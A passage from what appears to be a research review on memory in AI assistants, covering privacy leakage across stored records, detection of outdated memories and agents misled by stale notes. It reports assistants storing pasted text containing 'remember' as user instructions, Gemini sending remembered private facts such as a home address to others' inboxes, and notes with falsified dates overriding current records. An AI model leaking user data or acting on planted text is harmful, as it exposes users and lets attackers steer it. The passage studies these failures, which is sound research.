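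*CIMemories* supplies finished memories, whereas Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, had memory systems build their own records from invented conversations, no single one of which revealed the secret. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. Another day she mentions the code she used to book it, and later she comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three records show when and where she is going for counselling. If she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling even though the list doesn't require it.

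The team's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 such cases. Three AI validators confirmed that no single conversation was enough to establish the secret, and at least two of the validators had to recover it from the full set. Six memory systems then processed the conversations in order. For the later task, each system retrieved up to five records, and the model Qwen3.5-9B, which was told not to volunteer unnecessary private facts, wrote the answer. The researchers counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

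By this measure, between 5.9% and 13.9% of cases ended in disclosure, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the original conversations in full and zero when it received no history. Some of the difference between systems came from lost information. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, supplied all three details in only 60.2% of trials, while A-Mem, which had the highest, always supplied them. A-Mem also led to disclosure in 15 cases where the full conversations did not. Some of these may reflect chance variation between runs, but A-Mem links its notes, which could also make a connection easier for the model to find.

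Yang and colleagues tested the role of these connections by replacing the names and codes that several records shared with a different label each time they appeared. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date remained readable. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A privacy filter that checks each record for sensitive details would treat both versions alike, even though the original was much more likely to expose the user.

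Removing the details themselves eliminated disclosure with A-Mem, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 20.2% to 5.2%. Because completion was already low, it is hard to judge how much this protection would reduce a more capable assistant's task completion. The team repeated the main test with seven models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, and every memory system led to some disclosures with every model. However, AI judges scored all the answers, and the team has not yet had people check the scores systematically.

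In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, using free accounts in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users with about 83 attributes each, including diet, finances, illnesses and drug use. They chose unusual values where they could, so that a correct answer was more likely to come from the account's memory than from a guess.

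The fictional users revealed these facts in two ways. In some conversations they mentioned them while getting help with an ordinary task, without asking the assistant to remember anything. In others they asked for help with a pasted document or email that happened to contain words such as "remember". The researchers then deleted the chats but not the saved memories, and checked what remained. After the ordinary conversations, ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the facts, Copilot 39.8% and Claude 31.3%. With the pasted text, Copilot's share rose to 65.1% and Claude's to 47.0%, apparently because the assistants treated a word in the document as an instruction from the user.

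The users could not see everything the assistants had kept. After the ordinary conversations, asking about specific attributes revealed an average of 21.2 percentage points more of them than the memory pages displayed. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes. This fits OpenAI's warning that its summary may omit details.

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the saved memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT's answers to direct questions about facts from the ordinary conversations were still correct 26.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, because an attribute such as relationship status has few possible values. Copilot's rate was 23.8% after the ordinary conversations but only 1.9% after the pasted text, so something other than its general deletion policy may have affected the figures, perhaps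 the timing of deletion on particular accounts.

Most of these tests ask an assistant for facts about its own account holder. Under contextual integrity, returning a fact to the person who supplied it is not an improper disclosure, although keeping it after she has deleted it may be a serious problem. In another test, the researchers gave Gemini access to email and counted a leak when a remembered fact that was absent from the current conversation reached another person's inbox. Gemini leaked the fact in 31.9% of attempts and 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and an immigration status. But the prompts targeted particular attributes, much as text planted by an attacker might, so the result does not show how often an ordinary email would reveal them. The other four assistants did not send email on their own in this experiment, so Gemini's rate cannot be compared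 with theirs.

### Applying the results to products

A product may store hundreds of notes, so a single note may have less influence than it would if placed directly before a question. But the number stored matters less if the product selects only a few for each answer. For a question about election news, it could easily retrieve the one note about the user's distrust of the media and put it close to the question, much as in Hagar's experiment.

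Stricter selection can prevent some of the harm, but it removes useful memories too. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that admits only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting they report, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed. A note about the user's beliefs is often relevant to the question's subject, so selecting for relevance may not exclude it.

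Fixed search results also limit what the citation experiment can show. In a real product, the agent might use the memory to write its search query, and a search for news that a Republican would like could return different articles. The experiment excludes this possibility, so it may underestimate how much the memory changes what a user reads. On the other hand, one in ten of its search results contained misinformation by design. If an ordinary search returned such articles less often, even an agent with Opus 5.5's tendencies would have fewer chances to cite them.

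A change in behaviour is not necessarily a fault, either. A user who has said she likes to read Reuters may be pleased to find it near the top of an answer, and an assistant that ignored her preference would be less useful. The change is harder to defend with the Republican note, because a user who mentions her party has not asked for sources that agree with it. Someone developing a theory about election fraud may want articles that support it, but she still needs to know which of their claims are false. Counting citations cannot show whether the assistant told her, so researchers would have to read the answers and ask users with real preferences which version served them better.

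Researchers could also make the two kinds of experiment more alike by saving Hagar's notes in real accounts, as Jarin and colleagues did with their fictional users, and asking the same election questions there. They would lose control of the search results and could no longer confirm that the note had reached the model. Answers would also vary more, so they would probably need many more trials to detect an effect as small as the shift in political balance, but a 33-point change in which publishers appear should be much easier to detect.

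## Whether models notice that a memory is out of date

An assistant can notice that a memory is out of date only if something else in its context, such as a date or a later message, suggests that the memory no longer holds. Users sometimes state a change outright, but they often just mention another event that implies it, and models are much worse at noticing these implied changes.

### Explicit and implicit conflict

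In an explicit conflict, a later statement negates or corrects an earlier one, as in "I no longer live in Seattle." Fairly simple software can handle changes that users state this plainly. *TEPA* (2026) compared ways of storing invented facts when a later statement directly replaces an earlier one. Keeping only the latest value of each fact led to correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 58% for a memory that added statements without removing any. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) found that leading models with the whole history in context made no mistakes when every update had the same clear wording.

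In an implicit conflict, new information makes a memory out of date, but the user doesn't say so. For example, a user might tell her assistant that she enjoys cycling to work every day and ask about gear. Months later, she says she broke her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. She doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans her commute should stop suggesting the bike. A rule that keeps the latest value would miss this conflict because she never supplies a new value for her commute.

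Chao and colleagues, whose benchmark STALE (May 2026) tests for this problem, define an implicit conflict by two conditions. Let mₒ be the earlier message and mₙ the later one. Let a be an attribute of the user, such as how she commutes, and vₒ(a) the belief about that attribute that mₒ supports. K is ordinary knowledge of the world, for example that people with broken legs can't cycle. Under the first condition, the later message and world knowledge together rule out the old belief:

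K, mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a),

where ⊨ means "imply" and ¬ means "not". Under the second condition, no message since the earlier one has said so in words:

¬ExplicitInv(mⱼ, vₒ(a)) for every j with o < j ≤ n.

ExplicitInv(m, v) is true when message m explicitly negates or corrects v, or marks it as obsolete. The condition covers the messages in between as well as the last one, because a remark like "I've given up cycling" would already have made clear that v was out of date.

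STALE has two types of implicit conflict. In a same-attribute conflict (Type I), both messages concern one attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a knock-on conflict (Type II), a change to one attribute makes a belief about another one false. For example, a broken leg changes a user's health, which rules out her usual commute. Knock-on conflicts should be harder because nobody states the link between the two attributes.

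Calling the cycling memory "false" is slightly too strong. She still owns the bike, and the memory may apply again in three months, so an assistant that deleted it would have to relearn it.

### When asking is cheaper than acting

Even without a later message, the age of a memory is some evidence about whether it still holds. The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers. If facts of one kind change at a constant rate λ, the chance that a fact stored t years ago is still true is

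P = e^(−λt).

Suppose people move house once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. The probability that a stored address is still right is e^(−0.1), or 90%, after six months and e^(−0.6), or 55%, after three years.

An assistant about to send a parcel can use the stored address or ask the user to confirm it. Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of inconvenience and a misdirected parcel causes her 10. The expected inconvenience of acting without asking is 10 × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the address is still correct. That is 0.95 for the six-month-old address, so acting is very slightly better, and 4.5 for the three-year-old one, so the assistant should ask. The two options are equal at a little over six months. If a misdirected parcel caused 100 units of inconvenience, the assistant should start asking once the address is about 18 days old.

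Facts rarely change at a constant rate. A trip ends on a known date, and a student is more likely to move next month than someone who has lived in one house for twenty years. New evidence can also matter far more than a record's age. Suppose the user with the six-month-old address mentions setting up utilities in another city, and people who have moved are 50 times as likely to say this as people who haven't. The odds that the old address is still correct drop from 9.5 to 1 to about 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16%. An assistant that considered only the record's age would still send the parcel there. To use the evidence, the assistant must recognize that a remark about utilities bears on the address.

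### How STALE tests for implicit conflict

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of each type, with three questions about each, for a total of 1,200 questions. Its invented users are based on a list of 104 attributes in categories such as health, routines and possessions. For each scenario, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote an earlier statement, and GPT-5.2 wrote a later one that made it false. GPT-5.2 was told not to negate the earlier statement or mention anything from it. GPT-5.2 also checked whether the pair was plausible, whether the two statements conflicted and whether the conflict was implicit. Pairs that failed were sent back for another attempt.

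The team then reviewed the pairs by hand and discarded those that rested on a loose association or whose later statement was too weak to overturn the earlier one. Models expanded both statements in each pair into short chats, which became part of a history of 50 chats. The team also checked the date of the final questions, since a broken leg, for example, would have healed if the user asked about her commute a year later.

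Each scenario has a direct question, a question that assumes the old state, and a practical request. In the cycling example, the first asks whether the user still commutes by bike. The second asks for a maintenance plan on the assumption that the user rides every day. The third asks for a commute plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the leg. To pass, the model has to remember the injury unprompted and plan around it.

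Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers. Chao and colleagues compared 240 of its verdicts with human ones, and 95.8% matched. In every mismatch on practical requests, Gemini had rejected an answer that people accepted, so the true scores on those requests may be a little higher.

In each cell below, the score for same-attribute conflicts comes before the score for knock-on conflicts.

| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old state | Practical request | Overall |
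|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| LightMem (on GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem (on GPT-4o-mini) | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

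Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models that read the whole history. When the same attribute had changed, it recognized the change in 92% of cases when asked directly, but in only 30% when the question assumed the old state. So in most scenarios it could detect the change but would still have answered as if nothing had changed, for example by writing the maintenance plan for a user who had stopped cycling. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the test questions, and a smaller Gemini model marked them, which may have favoured it somewhat. The human check showed little sign of bias in the marking, though, because agreement was nearly as high for GPT-5.4 (95.0%) as for Gemini 3.1 Pro (96.7%).

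To explain the errors, the team examined the attention weights of two Qwen3.5 models, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its context. When the models answered correctly, they tended to give relatively more weight to the newer chat. They gave little weight to the older chat while processing the newer one, so there was hardly any sign that they had reconciled the two before the question arrived. These measurements are correlational, so they can't establish what caused the errors.

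### Updates that the system retrieves and the model ignores

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory frameworks, which extract and store notes instead of giving the model the full history. Only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini on its own. LightMem's records show where the updates were lost.

LightMem's search returned the new evidence in 77.5% of cases for direct questions and questions that assumed the old state. Even with that evidence, 56.1% of answers to direct questions were wrong, as were 99.0% of answers to questions that assumed the old state. For practical requests, the search returned the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, and 78.6% of the answers in those cases failed.

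Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the old record was among the three it compared with the new one, but it identified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store with equal status. In one scenario, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked whether she still lived in Seattle, the model correctly answered that she had moved. When then asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. The search for that question had ranked the old record first and the best Austin record tenth.

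*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also found that agents that use tools can fail to act on the latest information even when they have it. On the paper's hardest tasks, one memory system gave the agent the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30.

CUPMem, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, checks for outdated records when a new chat arrives instead of waiting for a question. It extracts anything that might be a change in the user's life, then looks for older records that the change could affect, including those in other categories. For example, a new injury prompts a check of how the user commutes. A model decides whether each old record is still valid, is stale, needs replacing, or has become doubtful without a known replacement. When a question comes, the harness presents only the valid records as current facts and treats stale ones as history.

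CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions that assumed the old state. On practical requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. The prototype relies on a list of categories that its designers wrote in advance. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

### Results with newer models

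All the memory frameworks in STALE ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table therefore shows what the frameworks added to that model, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform with a current one.

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran CUPMem with the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. (Their TRACE is a method for checking memories and is unrelated to Hagar's software of the same name.) On 60 knock-on conflicts, CUPMem scored 80.6% overall and 75% on practical requests, so much of its earlier weakness at applying a change probably came from GPT-4o-mini. The comparison isn't exact, because Xiong and colleagues turned each scenario into a story about an agent that leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed things. CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per scenario. TRACE, which checks the old memories only when the agent returns, used 500,000 and scored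 58.9% on the same scenarios.

The choice of model made a large difference in this version of the test too. On the full set of knock-on conflicts, TRACE scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B and 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The best of the simpler methods scored 70.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 30.0% or less with the other two models.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 original scenarios. It scored 39.5% with a search that selected about 5,700 tokens from each history. The search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, so many of the failures may come from missing evidence. The score therefore doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the full histories. Claude's results on same-attribute conflicts still followed the familiar pattern, with scores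 of 61.5% on direct questions, 63.5% on practical requests and 21.5% on questions that assumed the old state.

Sun and He then added a second stage that checks the draft answer before the user sees it. Listing the draft's claims about the user and comparing each with the memory works badly for practical requests, because an answer can list weekend outings near Seattle without stating that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in every answer to a question that assumed the old state, but in only 38% of answers to practical requests. The improved method, StateAuditor, also lists what has changed in the user's life and tests the draft against each change. With this check and a rewrite where needed, the score rose to 73.6%. The full process cost about $0.34 per scenario and added about five seconds to an answer.

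By these figures, the best systems now score well above the original 55.2%, at least when they spend extra computation on checking. None of the three studies tested the newer models in Hagar's experiment, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so those models' scores on the original test are unknown. There is also little public evidence about finished products. Patel notes that OpenAI reports 75.1% success on its own test of updating outdated information, up from 9.4% in 2024, but OpenAI has not released the test.

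### Old facts beside new ones

In STALE, a model can fail because it doesn't infer the change or because the old statement distracts it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the need for inference. It uses an existing set of invented facts, written as numbered statements, with instructions that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer in the test is Kyd.

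The team first varied how much text the search returned from a history of 455 statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of 100 questions correctly with about four statements in the context, and 32% with about 34. The context always included the newest version of the fact, so missing information doesn't explain the drop.

A more controlled test used the 74 questions whose fact had an older version. Each question came with four statements. In one condition, these were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, with nothing else changed. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases across both models where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the obsolete value.

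Because the two contexts were the same size, extra length can't explain the drop. However, the obsolete values often match ordinary knowledge, as with Beaumarchais, who did write the play. The old statement may have prompted the models to return to what they learned in training. Training alone didn't mislead them, since they always answered "Thomas Kyd" when the old statement was absent. But a model hasn't learned in training where a private individual lives, so an outdated address might mislead it less. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names, or with the order of the two values reversed in some items.

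Patel studied an agent that loses updated information before it is asked a question. The study used 78 questions from LongMemEval, an earlier recall benchmark in which some facts change. In one condition, the model read all the relevant conversations. In the other, it read one conversation at a time, kept rewriting notes of at most 300 characters, and then answered from the notes alone. Accuracy fell from 82% with the conversations to 63% with the notes for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 92% to 77% for GPT-5.4.

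The loss was larger over a longer history. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to about 48. Accuracy was still 28% with 24 times as much space for notes, as four answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Patel attributes the gap to poor handling of updates, but his main comparison can't separate that from ordinary forgetting. When asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. Its notes no longer mentioned Rachel, so the error didn't come from a stale value. Asking the same questions about facts that never changed would show whether they vanish from 300-character notes just as often, in which case the problem is note-taking in general.

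He also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by rewarding it for answering with the current value in invented timelines. After training, it answered 13 of the 78 questions correctly (16.7%), up from 7 (9.0%). This was a single training run, so it is only early evidence that training can help.

### Disputable answers in STALE

A question that assumes the old state may itself be new evidence. If the user herself says "since I ride to work every day" after reporting a broken leg, she may well have recovered. STALE partly avoids this problem by attributing these questions to an evaluator who talks about "the user" and has supposedly missed the later message. The evaluator's assumption is weaker evidence than the user's own word. The scoring is also fairly lenient, because an answer passes if it acknowledges the new state at all. A model could write the maintenance plan and still pass if it mentioned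 the leg. The very low scores therefore mean that most models never brought up the change. They don't measure how a model would weigh the user's own statement against an older one, which is the more common situation in practice.

Some of the implied changes are also uncertain. In one example, a user says she has got used to the pace of life in Portland, and later mentions finding a bark scorpion in her boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. STALE treats this as showing that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could be on holiday or staying with her parents. On direct questions, the model only has to recognize that the old belief may no longer hold. On practical requests, however, the judge is told to reject vague answers, and its instructions don't mention asking the user. A model that replied "Are you still in Portland?" might fail, even though asking could be the best option by the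 calculation above.

*StateFuse* (2026) offers some support for asking. In its agent task, memories that kept conflicting values visible prompted the agent to check before it acted, and it then succeeded every time. A memory that kept only the latest value led to confident mistakes in 40% of cases. But an assistant can easily ask too often. Sun and He's system sometimes added a follow-up question to its answer. On a test set where most cases had no conflict, AI judges rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary, depending on the judge. In terms of the earlier calculation, the system was asking when the stored value was almost certainly right.

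### Updating and preserving

Every scenario in STALE contains a memory that is out of date. A system that distrusted all old memories would therefore do well on the direct questions and on those that assume the old state, but it would be useless to someone whose life hadn't changed. A fair test also needs cases where the old memory is still correct.

The diagnostic suite of Ding and Wu (September 2026) has both. It consists of 56 short histories with four questions each. In half of them, a reliable source reports a real change and the memory system should accept it. In the other half it should keep what it has, for instance because the new value comes from a rumour or a mistaken remark by the assistant. Ding and Wu call the share of correct answers in the first group plasticity, P, and the share in the second group stability, S. They combine the two as

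balance = 2PS/(P + S).

A system with 100% on one and 0% on the other would have an average accuracy of 50% but a balance of zero.

| Memory system | Plasticity | Stability | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 91.1% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 81.7% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% | 62.5% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 41.5% |

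Five of the six systems were better at keeping a memory than at changing it, so the failures in STALE don't occur only because every case in that test contains a conflict. Systems with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. LangMem and Graphiti differ by less than three points overall, which could be chance, but Graphiti gave the previous value of a fact correctly in 96.4% of cases, compared with 67.9% for LangMem. LangMem did better on the current value, with 80.4% correct to Graphiti's 66.1%. The better system for a user therefore probably depends on whether she needs past or current information.

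A-Mem scored 5.1% in STALE and 88.4% in Ding and Wu's suite. The two tests differ in many ways, including the model that wrote the answers, which was GPT-4o-mini in STALE and Gemini 3 Flash in Ding and Wu's suite. When Ding and Wu replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen3-32B and left the stored memories unchanged, A-Mem's score fell to 72.8%. The order of the six systems hardly changed, so the suite does seem to measure something about the memories themselves. However, the suite is small, and a language model wrote part of the dialogue.

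Xiong and colleagues ran a larger test of the same trade-off, in which an agent returns to its team with memories that are valid half the time and stale half the time. An agent that restarted with an empty memory rejected every stale item but also lost every valid one. With Qwen3.5-122B, it still answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.3% for an agent using TRACE, which kept 96.0% of the valid items and rejected 98.8% of the stale ones. Someone who looked only at answer accuracy would have concluded that the agent should discard all its memories.

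An early version of Sun and He's checker caught 97.5% of real changes, but it also declared valid memories outdated in 5% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of case. The later version cut these false alarms to 5% or less, but it caught fewer real changes (87.5%).

A system can keep an outdated memory as history without treating it as current. *PACMI* (2026) gives the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney record should no longer affect restaurant suggestions, but it may be useful if she wants help with an Australian tax return. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of showing such records to a model. The model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when each fact's history was part of ordinary prose, and 72 when the system listed old and new versions as separate dated entries, because the list reintroduced the outdated values.

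## Why agents act on stale or conflicting memory

An agent may follow an outdated memory even when the correct answer is also in its context. To find out why, researchers put a wrong memory in the context and vary its date, label, position or timing. Unlike STALE, most of these experiments don't require the agent to infer a change from a passing remark.

### Measuring reliance and harm

Hu and Ramachandran tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, an agent has to book a room for a meeting. The meeting has moved to Room B, but a memory from before the move lists Room A.

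Stale-value reliance is the share of trials in which the agent acts on the outdated value:

reliance = P(a = s),

where a is the agent's choice and s is the outdated value, here Room A. Net harm is the accuracy lost by having the memory. If A₁ is the agent's accuracy with the memory and A₀ its accuracy without one, the difference is

Δ = A₁ − A₀,

and a negative Δ means that the agent would have done better with no memory at all.

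The 300 scenarios form two suites, Benefit and Safety. Benefit scenarios contain no current evidence, so the agent needs the memory. Safety scenarios contain both the memory and an up-to-date record, such as a dated calendar entry that lists Room B.

In the Benefit suite, reliance was 92% for the smallest model and 99% to 100% for the others. Accuracy fell from about 36%, close to chance with three options, to 4% or less. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems too harsh for these scenarios because the note was the only information about the room, and an agent that ignored it would have been guessing. A careful assistant might have asked whether the meeting had moved, but asking wasn't one of the options.

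Letting the smallest and largest models reason before answering didn't reduce their reliance on memory either. But that test used only the Benefit suite, where reasoning couldn't reveal the current room, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would help an agent that can see the calendar.

In the Safety suite, every model answered at least 98% of the scenarios correctly without a memory. A plain outdated note misled only the smallest model, which followed it in 19% of trials and lost 18 percentage points of accuracy. The 8B model never followed it.

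### Making an old note look new

The larger models did much worse when the note looked current. Hu and Ramachandran made it more convincing in three steps, such as giving it a more recent date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

| Model | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
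| 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

At level 3, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. In one scenario, the current record gave a traveller's gate as B12, but the model sent her to A4 because of the note.

The paper also reports the first level at which each model's accuracy drops by a statistically reliable amount. This is level 1 for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, although the 1.7B model followed the note in 43% of trials at that level and the 8B model in only 2%. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model suffers.

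The experiment mentioned earlier varied a note's label, date, source and position, and it shows which of these features matter. Each feature had two settings, so every Safety scenario had 16 versions. A feature's main effect is the average reliance across the eight versions with one setting, minus the average across the eight with the other. The table gives these effects in percentage points.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
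|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated newer than the current record | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date on the note had the largest effect on the two larger models. A one-day difference was enough, and larger differences hardly increased reliance on the note. In a separate test, the larger models also read dates more accurately, so they may have followed the note because they understood its date. However, the four models differ in other ways that could explain the result.

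A main effect can hide how features interact. In a follow-up test, the newer date no longer increased reliance on the note once its label was restored. But the label can't have fully protected the 8B model in the main experiment, where the newer date increased reliance by an average of 56 points. If the date had made no difference to labelled notes, that average could not have exceeded 50 points.

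Some of these effects also appear in other models. A newer date raised reliance by 53 points in a 3B Llama model and 41 points in an 8B one, but by only 6 points in a 1B one. Placing the note first never increased reliance in the Llama models, so that effect may be limited to the smallest Qwen3 model.

The problem also occurs with text that isn't presented as memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong statement as a document, the smallest model followed it in 62% of trials, compared with 31% when they called it a memory. The 8B model followed it in 2% of trials as a document and 3% as a memory.

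### Whether trusting a newer date is a mistake

Someone who reads conflicting statements about a meeting room from Monday and Tuesday would normally believe Tuesday's. The models may have done the same and been wrong only because the researchers had falsified the date.

When a newer note contradicts the calendar, the better choice depends on whether missed calendar updates are more common than misdated notes. Suppose that in 1,000 bookings, 20 last-minute changes reach the assistant's notes but not the calendar, and 100 old notes carry too recent a date. The calendar is then right in 100 of the 120 conflicts. If only 2 old notes have the wrong date, the newer note is right in 20 of 22. The models in the experiment had no information about how reliable the dates were.

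False dates could easily arise in practice. A background process might rewrite a summary every night and stamp it with that night's date, so a fact from March looks as if the user confirmed it yesterday. A harness could avoid this by storing the date the user stated the fact separately from the date the software last edited the record.

The design can't separate trust in notes from a general preference for the newest statement, because the newer note is always wrong. Hu and Ramachandran could separate them by adding scenarios in which the newer note is right, perhaps because the organizer moved the meeting and forgot to update the calendar. A model that followed the newest statement would do well on the new scenarios and badly on the existing ones, while a model that always trusted the calendar would do the opposite.

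Following the newer note is clearly a mistake if the agent knows which source takes precedence. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, the correct way to handle conflicting sources is to follow an established order of authority, even if another source is more recent. In Hu and Ramachandran's test with a note one day newer than the current record, marking the record as authoritative lowered reliance on the note by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 points in the 8B model, but made almost no difference in the two smaller models.

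A written rule to "prefer the newest authoritative source" had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the outdated note, which is unsurprising because the false date made that note look like the newest. The larger models' behaviour seems reasonable when nothing in the context ranks the sources, but mistaken otherwise.

Dates that are a poor guide to the answer can also sway models. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to search results and had seven models rank them. The models favoured passages with recent dates, and one passage moved by 95 places. Larger models showed less of this bias, unlike in the Qwen3 experiment, where larger models were more susceptible to dates.

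The two results may be compatible, because the studies cover different model sizes. The smallest open models that Fang and colleagues tested, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, are about the size of the largest Qwen3 model in the other study. Susceptibility to dates might rise as models learn to read them, then fall as they get better at weighing other evidence. No study here tests one model family across the whole range of sizes.

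### Adding metadata or resolving the conflict first

Hu and Ramachandran tried two remedies for scenarios that contain both an outdated statement and the current one. One adds each statement's source and date as metadata. The other resolves the conflict by removing the outdated statement before the model receives the scenario.

| Model | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy with metadata | Accuracy with conflict resolved |
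|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Metadata helped every model, but only the two larger ones reached 90%. It also depends on the same information that was falsified in the misleading notes, so displaying dates could make matters worse if a system's dates are unreliable.

Resolving the conflict worked almost perfectly because the researchers already knew which statement was wrong. A real memory system has to determine this itself, and it may delete the correct statement instead. The last column therefore shows the best result such a system could achieve.

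Software can detect when some kinds of memory become outdated. *EA-Graph* (2026) ties each claim that a programming agent stores about code to the version that supported it. When the code changes, the system withdraws the claim instead of giving it to the agent to weigh. A user's preferences have no source file to check against, so systems like CUPMem have to rely on a model's judgement.

Having a model resolve conflicts before it acts can work even when the same model ignores them while acting. *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested this in a game where the player has to cross a frozen lake on an 8 × 8 grid without stepping into a hole. The agent had a note about every square, but the researchers then changed some squares so that about 14% of the notes were wrong in the main setting. The agent saw a full and correct description of the current grid before every move.

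GPT-4o fell into a hole in 28.0% of games without notes and 74.4% with the outdated notes. When it first checked the notes in batches of ten and discarded those that contradicted the grid, the rate fell to 31.6%. GPT-4o could therefore recognize most of the outdated notes when that was its task, but often failed to reject them while choosing a move.

Perfect information about which notes were outdated did not significantly improve performance further. The agent also did no better with filtered notes than with no notes, which makes sense because the grid already showed everything the agent needed. Memory could only do harm in this game, so the results don't show how much filtering would hurt performance in a task where some old memories are useful.

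Filtering also depends on the model reading the evidence well. When the grid was shown as a picture instead of text, GPT-4o became much worse at spotting outdated notes, and filtering gave no consistent benefit across models.

*When Does Memory Help?* compared ways of resolving memory conflicts in agents that use tools. In a customer-support test, an agreed refund or a delivery address changed between sessions, and the agent had to act on the latest value. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 75% of these tasks when its memory searched old conversations, which returned old and new values together. It succeeded every time with either a memory that overwrote old values or one that rewrote its summary after each session.

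Combining search with the overwriting memory lowered success to 90%, probably because the search retrieved the old values. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared with three older models on two other kinds of task.

### Wrong advice during web tasks

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied how a memory affects an agent over many steps, which a single choice between two rooms can't show. Their agents had to complete tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. For each task, the researchers wrote a helpful memory and a misleading one, in the same format and of about the same length.

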